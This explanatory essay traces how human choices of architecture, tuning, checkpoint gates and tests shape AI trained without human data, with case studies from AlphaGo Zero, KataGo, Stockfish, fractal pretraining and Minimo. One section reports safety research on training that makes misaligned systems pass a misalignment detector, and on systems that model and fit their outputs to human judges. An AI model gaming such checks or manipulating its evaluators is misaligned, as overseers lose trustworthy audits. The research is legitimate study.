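# How model selection, tuning and evaluation bring human judgment into AI trained without human data

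## What is left for people to choose when an AI trains on no human data?

Most AI systems learn from records of what people have written, said or done. Others train only on games against copies of themselves (self-play), simulations, proofs that a computer can check, or data that another program generates. Data-free training, short for training free of human data, means training on examples that include no record of human behaviour. People still design the system, run it, evaluate it, change something and run it again, and in the end they keep one version and drop the others. Human judgment can enter the finished system through these choices.

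The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It played 4.9 million of them in about three days, without human intervention, and then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had begun by imitating human experts. AlphaGo Zero never trained on a human move, but its makers chose the type of network, how long it searched before each move, and the rule for replacing one saved version with another.

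David Silver, who led that work, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the goal as a system that learns everything from its own experience, without any imitation. The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Kahn notes that the person who trains the program sets that reward.

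### The inner loop and the outer loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The inner loop is the automatic process that adjusts those weights during a training run. In AlphaGo Zero one turn of it goes like this:

1. The network takes a board position as input and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v).
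2. A search procedure uses the network to try out 1,600 continuations and arrives at its own move probabilities (π). These usually favour stronger moves than the network's first guess, and the program picks its move from them.
3. The game ends and the rules determine the winner (z, which is +1 or −1).
4. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
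5. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

Step 4 consists of making one number as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third penalises large weights (θ stands for all the weights). The rules supply z, and the program supplies π, p and v. But Silver and colleagues set c to 0.0001 and decided that the first two terms should count equally, and the inner loop never revises either decision.

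People or programs revise such decisions in the outer loop, the cycle in which they look at results, change the design and train again, or pick one trained system over another. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide for engineers, divides this work into four repeated steps: pick a goal for the next round of experiments, design and run them, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change.

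Much of what people adjust is either architecture or hyperparameters. The architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. For example, people can choose whether one network outputs both the moves and the predicted winner, or two networks output one each. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before or outside weight training, such as the constant c or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The outer loop also includes choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 steps, so its three-day run of 700,000 steps produced about 700.

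People often make these choices by trial and error. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes "grad student descent", in which a supervisor hands the search for an architecture to several graduate students, who try different options to see what works. The name is a joke on *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, describe a practice that is only somewhat more orderly: some researchers tune by hand, some sweep through a few settings within ranges they picked, and some use automatic search. Even automatic search needs a person to define the search space, which lists the settings that may vary and how far, because the search algorithm doesn't help with that.

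The same researchers tested training algorithms that eliminate one setting, the base learning rate, on eight tasks involving images, text, speech and graphs. These algorithms did poorly when their other settings were left at the default values from the literature. After a search for values that suited all eight tasks at once, the best of them were competitive with conventional algorithms tuned the same way, though not clearly better. Users still had to make a choice equivalent to deciding in advance how long training would last.

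A more general argument is that some human choice always remains. A program that tunes hyperparameters has hyperparameters of its own, a second program could tune those, and so on, until, as *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a thesis on network design, puts it, someone has to do the highest level by hand. This seems right, but it doesn't show how much the human choice affects the result. Someone who sets the budget for a week of automatic search has influenced the result much less than someone who inspected forty designs and kept a favourite.

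Published papers are a poor guide to which of these happened. Google's *Deep learning tuning playbook* says that papers gloss over the process behind their final results to present a cleaner story, and that engineers rarely document the recipes they use.

### Elo ratings, bits and mutual information

To compare or grade trained systems fairly, engineers need to test them on a held-out set, which is data they keep out of training. One held-out set for AlphaGo Zero was GoKifu, a collection of professional games.

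Measuring playing strength requires opponents but no held-out set. An Elo rating measures strength from wins and losses between players, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The rating depends only on results, so how a player wins doesn't affect it.

The natural unit for measuring the influence of human judgment is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Learning which of eight equally likely candidates someone picked gives you three bits, because three yes/no questions are enough to identify the pick.

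Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one thing from knowing another. Suppose an expert judges half of a set of positions won and half lost, and a program agrees with her on 75% of each half. Knowing the program's verdict on a position then gives you about 0.19 bits of information about hers. Perfect agreement would give you one bit, and 50% agreement would give you none.

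Silver and colleagues checked how often AlphaGo Zero's network gave its highest probability to the move that a professional had actually played. After three days of training, it did so in 49% of positions, while a random legal move would match well under 1% of the time. The network's preferences therefore shared a lot of information with those of professionals, although it had trained on none of their games. Most of that overlap presumably comes from Go itself, since the same moves are good for both. Mutual information measures how closely two things go together, but not whether one was the source of the other, so it can't show how much human judgment the outer loop lets in.

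### Four ways to use the same test

People can evaluate an AI with a test they made, such as measuring the share of professional moves that a Go network predicts. How the test influences the network depends on what the developers do with the score.

- They can only report it. The system is already finished, they run the test and publish the number, and nothing from the test enters that system. The number may still influence what they build next.
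- They can choose among finished systems, training ten networks and keeping the one that scores best. No weight in any network moves because of the test, but the test decides which network survives.
- They can let it guide the next design. A low score suggests a deeper network, they train one, and they look at the score again.
- They can make it a training target. The expert's move goes into the formula that the inner loop minimises, and every weight shifts to match it.

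An AI is trained directly on human judgment only when that judgment is the training target. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues did this with a second network of the same architecture, which they trained for comparison to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It matched 54.3% of the professional moves in the held-out set. The self-taught network matched 49%, a figure that was reported but not used as a training target. The network trained on human games was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

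MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that choosing a system by a test differs in kind from training on that test. In MacDermott's example, 10% of your training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one that has the aims you intended, and you have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If you test each system only at the end of training, and discard it and try another idea when it fails, the system you finally accept has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. Now suppose you train on the test instead, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass. Training will probably find that change, so every system will pass and the chance that the one you accept is aligned will be only about 10%.

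The 50% follows strictly from the set-up, but the set-up generously assumes that candidates are drawn independently and without reference to the test. As MacDermott himself says, engineers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next and push the score as high as they can. He thinks ordinary tuning is still closer to random trial than to gradient descent, which is plausible, but he bases this on practice rather than a derivation. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training measures and validation measures as separate, since most training objectives already correlate somewhat with whatever the reserved test measures. Using a test to guide the next design therefore falls somewhere between selection and training, depending on how many rounds people run and how closely they follow the score.

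### Who supplies the verdict

Tests also differ in where their answers come from. AlphaGo Zero tested new checkpoints automatically. Each one played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it as the generator of training games only if it won more than 55%. Silver and colleagues chose this margin to avoid selecting on noise, and it does that reasonably well. If the games are independent, a checkpoint exactly as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time. This is outer-loop selection, since a program picks one trained network over another, but the rules of Go determine who won each game, so no person gives an opinion on the candidates.

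Suppose instead that a strong player had reviewed each checkpoint's games and kept the networks whose style she liked. Each decision to keep or reject a network would then provide up to one bit of information about her taste, specific to that network.

A score can depend on human judgment even when a computer calculates it. For example, a computer can count how many professional Go moves a network predicts, but people chose those moves, so a network scores well by resembling them. To check whether a score depends on human judgment, we can ask if the network's evaluation would change if the people behind it had different opinions. Their opinions would not change who wins a Go game, but they would change how well the network matches expert moves and whether its play looks right.

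Human judgment enters the machine-run gate at one place, the choice of signal. People decided to select candidates by their wins and set the threshold at 55% of 400 games. They made this choice once and applied it to every candidate. People have to make such a choice whichever kind of signal they pick.

### Why anyone counts

Some safety researchers would like to have very capable systems that know little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the fullest case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. A human model is a representation inside an AI system of what people think, want, approve of or do, and their main worry is that human models make the system's work harder to check. If an AI that knows about transit but nothing about planners designs a city's transit network, the planners' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the AI also has a good model of what planners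 approve of, it may have partly fitted the design to them, and their approval is weaker evidence. In the terms above, the mutual information between the system's outputs and its judges has gone up, so the audit is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system which models people well is closer to one that manipulates them, and that a bug does more harm in a system whose goals refer to human preferences. They concede that a system without human models would be harder to put to good use. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. But even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and when engineers reject bad-looking designs and debug the system, they push the whole process somewhat towards designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this outer-loop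 pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside training, though they do not quantify either.

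## Which human judgments shaped AlphaGo Zero and later game programs?

AlphaGo Zero is a good case for studying this outer-loop pressure because its developers published most of their settings and explained where many of them came from. They made many choices, and where they report using a Go test to make one, the test nearly always counted wins and losses, so opinions about what good Go looks like had few ways to influence the results.

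### AlphaGo Zero, choice by choice

Silver and colleagues used a residual network, a state-of-the-art design from image recognition in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. A design for images suits Go well because the board is a 19 × 19 grid. Researchers had come to favour residual networks largely because they were good at matching the labels that people give to photographs. Human judgment about what pictures show therefore helped to shape AlphaGo Zero's architecture, but it's hard to see how that judgment could have given the network Go players' preferences.

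The AlphaGo Zero team chose the training settings "accordingly", which seems to mean that they followed what worked for similar image networks. They cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001, following what they call the standard schedule. They gave the two prediction errors equal weight because game results are already on a scale from −1 to +1. They mention no tests behind these choices, so they probably relied on their own experience.

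Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, using Gaussian process optimisation to find the values that made the program strongest in self-play. This required a trained network, so they used one from a preliminary run. Before a second, 40-day run with a larger network, they tuned the search again using the network from the earlier three-day run. Somebody must also have looked at the preliminary run and decided that the design was worth continuing. The paper does not describe what that person looked at, which is probably the largest gap in the published account.

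Later accounts sometimes overstate how much of AlphaGo Zero's tuning was automatic. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that Bayesian optimisation (the family of methods that includes Gaussian process optimisation) tuned AlphaGo Zero's hyperparameters. The original AlphaGo Zero paper says this only about the search hyperparameters.

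The team also listed the knowledge of Go they built in: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They left out human advice that every earlier program had used, a ban on filling your own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive).

The table sorts these choices and measurements by the four uses of a test and by the source of the signal.

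| Choice or measurement | Use | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Guided the design | Human, but about images: results in image recognition |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | Guided the design | Human: the makers' experience, with no test named |
| Search settings | Guided the next candidate | Machine: wins and losses in self-play |
| Checkpoint gate (over 55% of 400 games) | Chose among trained networks | Machine: wins and losses |
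| Game winner and search probabilities | Training target | Machine: the rules and the program's own search |
| Strength of four alternative architectures | Reported | Machine: wins and losses |
| Prediction of professional moves and results | Reported | Human: professional games |
| Matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol | Reported, to set the Elo scale | Mixed: human opponents, with winners decided by the rules |

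Human Go appears only in the last two rows. Silver and colleagues plotted how well each successive network predicted the professional moves in GoKifu and the winners of those games. They call GoKifu a validation set, a term engineers often use for data that helps them choose between systems. But they don't say they used these scores to choose any checkpoint, and the only rule they give for promoting one is the 55% gate.

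The AlphaGo Zero team's comparison of architectures also suggests that resemblance to professional play had little influence on its design choices. The team trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Combining move prediction and winner prediction in a single network slightly lowered accuracy on professional moves but raised playing strength by about 600 Elo, and AlphaGo Zero uses the single network. Someone selecting for accuracy on professional moves would have kept two separate networks. This evidence is limited because the training games came from a run of AlphaGo Zero that already used the single network. The comparison shows which design does better on each measure, but not how the team first chose between them.

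The two measures based on human games ranked AlphaGo Zero's networks differently. The network from the 40-day run predicted 51.3% of professional moves, against 49.0% for the three-day network, but it was slightly worse at predicting who won professional games (a mean squared error of 0.180 against 0.177).

Fan Hui, the professional player and European champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, had a more direct role. He is an author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and its list of contributions credits him with helping to build the evaluation framework and advising on the project, but gives no details of his advice. A strong player who watches a program's games may notice that it mishandles some kind of position, and the engineers may then change the design. Human judgment about Go could easily enter this way without appearing in a list of settings.

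### Matches against people as a measuring stick

Programs that play only each other have no fixed point on the human Elo scale. Ratings from self-play alone come out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues tied the scale to human play by including the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. On the resulting scale, the version that beat Lee Sedol is rated 3,739, and the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days is rated 5,185.

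Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain where the inflation comes from in *ELF OpenGo*. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open-source Go program, which reimplements AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. If you rate each version by its games against the previous one, the rating rises whenever the new version beats the previous one, even if it has become worse against older versions. The total rise also depends on how many versions you compare. In ELF OpenGo's main run, the self-play rating did not show a loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps that appeared under a different rating method.

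AlphaGo Zero's published ratings were anchored to two human matches. Removing those matches would change the ratings, and so could change what people believe about the program, but the same checkpoints would still pass the selection test.

An April 2018 prototype of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals, who all ranked among the world's top 30. The program had 50 seconds per move and the professionals had no time limit. Nobody can reproduce the prototype exactly because the team changed the code while training it. Tian and colleagues then used the prototype as an opponent for the networks of their main run, which drew level with it after about a million training steps and were winning 60% of games by the end of the run. They picked their final network, from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million, by playing networks against each other. The professionals never played that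 network, but their losses had established the strength of the prototype that the team used to measure it.

This kind of anchor stops working once people can no longer compete with the programs. Pohl (2026), who maintains a rating list of chess engines, writes that realistic human Elo numbers for engines no longer exist. He calls his own scale "Celo", for computer Elo, and anchors it by assigning one version of the engine Stockfish a rating of 3,854.

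### What AlphaGo Zero inherited

DeepMind began tuning search settings automatically before AlphaGo Zero. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how this was done for the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. The researchers focused on settings that control play, such as how widely to search and how to use the time on the clock, because people knew less about choosing these than about tuning a neural network.

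They first varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. With 400 graphics processors, each value took about 6.7 hours, so six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. Bayesian optimisation is cheaper because it uses earlier results to decide what to try next:

1. People pick the settings to tune (between 3 and 10 of them, depending on the task) and a fixed version of AlphaGo to play against.
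2. AlphaGo plays 50 games with one combination of settings, and the tuning program records the win rate.
3. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, uses all the results so far to estimate the win rate of combinations that nobody has tried, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The tuning program picks the combination with the largest expected improvement, E[max(f(θ) − f\*, 0)]. Here f(θ) is the unknown win rate of combination θ, and f\* is a target, usually the best result so far.
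5. After many rounds, typically no more than a few hundred, it recommends the combination with the highest estimated win rate.

A batch of 50 games gives a noisy measurement. A combination that wins half its games in the long run will often score 43% or 57% in one batch. The method handles this noise by using a model that pools information from similar combinations.

In two design rounds before the Lee Sedol match, automatic tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 Elo. Tuning how AlphaGo divided its time gave a win rate of 66.5% against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each move. On these tasks, automatic tuning mostly replaced human judgment about the settings, and the best values were very different from the defaults people had found by hand. Settings also interacted, so in some cases adjusting them one or two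 at a time could not have produced the best combination.

People still contributed ideas, and one episode shows how. AlphaGo judged positions in two ways: a value network estimated who would win, and rollouts, which are quick games played out to the end, showed who did win. Chen and colleagues wanted the balance between the two to change over the course of a game, and they wrote a formula for it:

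r = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + a·m + b·log n)

In this formula, r is the mixing ratio, m is the move number and n is the number of times the search has visited the position. The function σ keeps r between 0 and 1, and the tuner looks for the best r₀, a and b. Tuning went badly because the best value of r₀ depended heavily on a. The researchers saw in a plot of the results that, with b set to zero, all the good combinations gave nearly the same ratio, 0.48, at around move 150. This fitted their existing knowledge that AlphaGo's games against itself were usually decided between moves 150 and 200. They rewrote the formula around move 150, and r₀ and a stopped interfering with each other. The researchers had changed which formulas the tuner could consider, but wins and losses still determined which one AlphaGo used.

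Tuning also affected the training data. AlphaGo's networks learned partly from games that fast versions of the program played against themselves, searching for about a quarter of a second per move. Chen and colleagues tuned these fast players separately and gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo in four key versions. Better players produced better games to learn from, so the tuning choices influenced the networks' weights.

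After each round, the tuners passed what they had learned, including the tuned values, to the team building the next version. As the program developed, tuning gave more and more weight to the value network, which eventually led the team to drop rollouts. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, still used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero never used them.

Human data thus influenced AlphaGo Zero indirectly, although the program never trained on any. The tuning games of the earlier, human-trained AlphaGo showed that rollouts were becoming less useful, and that conclusion carried over to AlphaGo Zero. The influence looks small, because keeping or dropping rollouts is a single yes/no decision about the search and contains no information about which moves people prefer. A team with no human-trained predecessor could also have tested AlphaGo Zero with and without rollouts,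 and might well have reached the same conclusion.

### What later teams tuned, and by which signal

AlphaZero plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings for all three games, except for the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. The developers scaled this noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The 2018 article also lists the learning-rate schedule as an exception. AlphaZero beat the strongest specialised programs in chess and shogi with the same network design and nearly the same settings, so those settings probably contain little that is specific to Go or to the tastes of Go players.

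DeepMind had AlphaZero play chess matches against Stockfish from the 12 most common human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero won the match from every opening. DeepMind (2018) describes these matches as a check of robustness. AlphaZero had already finished training, so the choice of human openings affected the reported results but not the training.

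AlphaZero's developers also removed the checkpoint gate. The program keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest version to generate games. Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches by training small networks for 12 hours each way, and the one trained without a gate won 100 games to 0. They attributed this to speed, since training no longer has to stop and wait for test games. The program could therefore do without the human-chosen 55% threshold, at least at that scale.

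Tian and colleagues had to choose two search constants for ELF OpenGo because the DeepMind papers don't specify them. One controls how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried. They settled on 1.5 after preliminary experiments, and in short training runs it produced networks that played better than those trained with 0.5 or 5.0. The other, called virtual loss, stops parallel parts of the search from all examining the same move. They chose 1 because it has an intuitive meaning, then tested it in games against values from 0.1 to 5.0, none of which won more than half the time.

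They also tracked how often the network agreed with professionals, using 1,000 games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement levelled off at about 46% after some 125,000 training steps, but the network kept getting stronger for roughly another million steps. Anyone choosing checkpoints by this measure could hardly have distinguished an early network from the much stronger later ones. This is the best evidence from these programs that selecting for human-like play and selecting for strength can lead to different choices.

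Another test came more directly from human ideas about Go. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run right across the board, and beginners learn it early. Silver and colleagues had noticed that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, where their prototype had been playing. They took the decisive position from each game, then rotated and reflected these to get 800 positions. Their network never fully mastered ladders. It got worse at them after each cut in the learning rate before recovering, and searching four times as many continuations reduced the mistakes without eliminating them. The rules determine whether a ladder works, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people chose to test ladders because people find them easy. Tian and colleagues used the results to understand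 the network and do not report changing its design in response.

KataGo is another Go program that starts from random play. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) gave its network information about ladders and a few other Go-specific features, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones. He then removed parts of the design one at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and rated them all solely by wins and losses in roughly 147,000 games between programs. Human knowledge of Go made learning faster, since KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength without the Go-specific features and two small endgame shortcuts.

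Wu left other settings almost untested. He added several training targets, such as predicting who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, and he describes their weights as mostly guesses. He aimed to make each one matter 10% to 40% as much as the main targets, and he could not do enough runs to tune them. These guesses were human choices, but human judgment of the program's play had little influence on them, because Wu did not try several weights and keep the network he liked best.

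KataGo has a lenient checkpoint gate. A candidate needs to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network. If the games are independent, an equally strong candidate would pass about 53% of the time, compared with roughly 2% under AlphaGo Zero's rule.

The clearest human preference in any of these programs is in what KataGo plays for. AlphaGo Zero cares only about winning, so half a point is as good as fifty. Wu wanted a program that would help amateurs analyse their games and would play well when one side starts with extra stones, so he made KataGo value its margin as well. Its search maximises the expected value of

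sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. At the first setting, finishing 19 points better than expected on a full-size board adds 0.25, while the difference between losing and winning is 2. Winning still dominates, but the preference affects which moves the search favours, and the network trains to predict the search. An idea about what amateurs need therefore became part of the training target without any amateur's moves or opinions entering the data.

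Wu varied the training games for the same purpose, changing the rules, the board size and the compensation for playing second. He also had KataGo practise with extra stones and from positions that strong players would never reach. He thinks most of this made little difference to its strength. He decided in advance what would be useful and wrote it into the program. As far as he reports, no one's judgment of a finished network influenced these decisions.

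Later projects build on such choices. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of learning chess with limited computing power, takes KataGo as its closest precedent. KataGo's mix of quick and thorough searches and its additional training targets motivated several of the paper's experiments. The paper warns that the usefulness of these techniques depends on the game, which is a good reason to test inherited choices again.

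### Stockfish and its opening book

People have been changing and testing Stockfish, the chess engine that AlphaZero beat, for much longer than AlphaZero. In 2017 Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure, and both people and programs had tuned the weights of these features. It has since adopted a neural network. Volunteers propose changes, and a public system called Fishtest tests them by having the changed engine play the current one.

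Most of these tests are sequential, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. Volunteers' computers play the games and report the results after every eight, and the test stops as soon as the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. The contributor's reasons for liking a change don't affect whether it passes. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system sorts each pair of games into one of five results, from two losses to two wins, because this takes fewer games than scoring each game separately as a win, draw or loss. New networks go through the same kind of test as any other change, first in fast games and then in slower ones, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*.

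People choose the starting positions for test games. Two versions of a very strong engine usually draw from a balanced position, and draws reveal little about which is better, so testers start from positions that favour one side. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends a book of such positions, UHO_Lichess_4852_v1, for strong engines. A user names the same book in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion among Stockfish's contributors.

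UHO stands for Unbalanced Human Openings. Pohl, who created the original sets, included only moves from games in which both players were rated at least 2200. In a forum thread, *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, he says that Stockfish's developers built their own, much larger file mostly from the game databases of Lichess, a website where people play chess. So the openings very probably come mainly from human games, though the source for this is Pohl, not Stockfish's documentation. A participant in another thread, *UHO 2024 released*, argues that nobody could build a book of unbalanced openings without weak human moves, presumably because strong players on both sides would keep the position level.

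Human behaviour therefore affects which changes are accepted into Stockfish, even though the rules of chess decide every game. If people had played different openings, Fishtest would start games from different positions, and some changes that now pass might fail. The influence is probably weak. Both engines play the same positions with both colours, so a change helps if it makes the engine stronger in the kinds of position that people's openings lead to, and playing like a person brings no advantage in itself. Judging how much this has shaped Stockfish would require knowing how many changes have been tested from the book and whether the networks also trained on human games.

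Contributors argue about the opening book. The user who started the discussion had two copies of Stockfish play 1,000 games from it, with one copy searching twice as many positions as the other. That copy won 416, lost 122 and drew 462. The user estimated that about a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that the side with the worse position would lose even with the larger search. A good patch adds only 0.5 to 2 Elo, so it would rarely change the result of a game from these openings. One reply, written on the project's behalf, said that the developers were tracking the problem and saw no urgent need to change the book. Another told the user to make a better book and test it with the project's procedure for comparing books.

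## How do human-chosen tests and human observers steer training outside board games?

The rules of Go and chess determine who won, so developers could make most of their choices without asking anyone to judge the play. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether a network has learned to recognise images or whether a theorem is worth proving. Developers in these fields compare designs on tests that people wrote or labelled, or they look at what a system does and change the system if they don't like the results.

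### Images drawn by formula

Engineers often train an image network in two stages. Pretraining on a large collection of images teaches it to detect general features such as edges and textures, and fine-tuning on a smaller collection teaches it a particular task. The standard collection for pretraining is ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs that people sorted into categories. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) replaced ImageNet with fractals, intricate patterns that a short formula can generate.

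Each category of fractal is a set of two to eight transformations of the plane, and six random numbers define each transformation. To draw an image, a program moves a point about 200,000 times, each time applying one of the transformations at random and marking where the point lands. Small changes to the numbers produce more images in the same category. The network learns to predict each image's category, so pretraining uses no photographs or human labels.

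But Kataoka and colleagues chose the generator's settings by results on photographs. They varied one setting at a time. For each value, they generated a set of fractals, pretrained a network on it, fine-tuned that network on photographs with human labels, and recorded its accuracy. They did this with four collections of photographs. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks.

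| Setting | Values compared | Value preferred | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 16 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| Images per category | 16 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| Type of mark | Dots, varying patches, one fixed patch | One fixed patch | 5.5 |
| Share of the image that the fractal fills | 5% to 25% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Variation within a category | Five levels | Second highest | 0.9 |
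| Number of marks | 100,000 to 400,000 | 200,000 | 0.9 |
| Width of the image in pixels | 256 to 1,024 | 256 or 362 | 3.3 |

Choosing one value from each row picks out one of about 55,000 possible generators, which takes just under 16 bits. The human labels probably supplied far fewer bits. Three of the settings changed accuracy by less than a point, and Kataoka and colleagues give only one result per value, so those differences could easily be due to chance. They chose 200,000 marks partly because the images were quicker to draw. Two of the three largest effects came from having more categories and more images, which concerns the quantity of data and carries little information about objects such as cats or trucks.

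In the final comparison, a network without pretraining reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one pretrained on 10,000 categories of fractals reached 94.1%, and one pretrained on ImageNet reached 96.8%. The researchers had used CIFAR-10 to help choose the settings, so its score may overstate the benefit of fractals. But the settings evidently also work on images that played no part in the search. Fractal pretraining raised accuracy from 58.9% to 73.6% on Pascal VOC 2012, another set of photographs, and from 1.1% to 29.2% on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. ImageNet pretraining reached 85.8% on Pascal VOC 2012 and 17.5% on Omniglot.

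Later researchers reused some of these choices. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) used the fractals to pretrain a newer type of network, and the results were similar to those from a method that learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Formula-driven Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a new generator that projects three-dimensional fractals onto images from random viewpoints. Its basic version again has 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each.

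*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of image generators. Some scatter overlapping shapes at random (a "dead leaves" image), some produce noise with chosen statistical properties, and some use an untrained StyleGAN, a network that generates pictures. Training on these images made the learning networks' outputs more similar for two crops of the same image and less similar for crops of different images, with no categories to predict.

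Baradad and colleagues first tested each generator by training a small network on 105,000 of its images. They scored the results on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and on a benchmark of 19 other tasks. They then chose one of the best generators of each type and trained a larger network on 1.3 million of its images. To score a network on the full ImageNet, they trained a simple classifier on its outputs using labelled photographs. Dead leaves gave 20.0% accuracy, fractals 23.9%, untrained StyleGAN 38.1% and a mixture of four generators 40.1%. Pretraining on ImageNet itself gave 67.5%, and a network with random weights gave 4.4%.

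Photographs influenced these generators before any testing. In many photographs, the strength of detail at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f^α, with α close to 1, and Baradad and colleagues built this pattern into several generators. For the larger runs, they also reused training settings that earlier researchers had found to work on ImageNet, though they noted that other settings might work better for generated images. AlphaGo Zero similarly used a network design from image recognition.

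Of the properties measured afterwards, resemblance to the test photographs predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of −0.85 between accuracy and a standard measure of distance from those photographs. Picking generators by accuracy on photographs therefore tends to favour images that statistically resemble photographs. Much of this resemblance is in edges, colours and textures, which depend more on the physical world than on anyone's opinion. Human judgment comes in mainly through the labels, since a network scores well if its outputs separate the things people chose to photograph and name.

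### Theorems that people find worth proving

In formal mathematics a computer can check every proof, so correctness is as objective as the result of a Go game. But a proof checker can't tell you which statements deserve a proof. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called Minimo that invents its own. It starts with a language model with random weights and the axioms of one field (logic, arithmetic or group theory), and goes through five rounds of the following loop:

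1. The model writes 200 conjectures. A filter restricts it to well-formed statements, since at first it would otherwise produce gibberish.
2. A search procedure, guided by the model, tries to prove each one.
3. The program collects training examples from the searches. A failed search usually proves other statements along the way, and the program relabels these as if they had been the goal. Poesia and colleagues call this hindsight relabelling.
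4. The model trains on the proofs. It also trains on the proved statements, with labels for how hard they were, so that it can aim for hard ones in the next round.

Poesia and colleagues trained Minimo without any human-written examples, then tested it on theorems of logic from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces people to formal proof. Minimo proved more of the problems in both sets as training went on, and it proved four of Kleene's theorems only after the last round.

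As far as the paper reports, these grades did not guide the design. Poesia and colleagues justify their training settings by saying that training was stable and the error had stopped falling by the end of each round. They did adapt the test to Minimo, which can't store a theorem and use it later, by selecting theorems that a prover could reasonably reach straight from the axioms.

In one partial exception, a test written by people helped to defend a design choice. With hindsight relabelling, the share of arithmetic conjectures that Minimo could prove fell in the later rounds, which might look like a fault. Poesia and colleagues cite the results on the human-written test, the Natural Number Game, as a sign that the failed attempts still helped training. Their main argument for relabelling, though, was that Minimo's conjectures became too easy without it.

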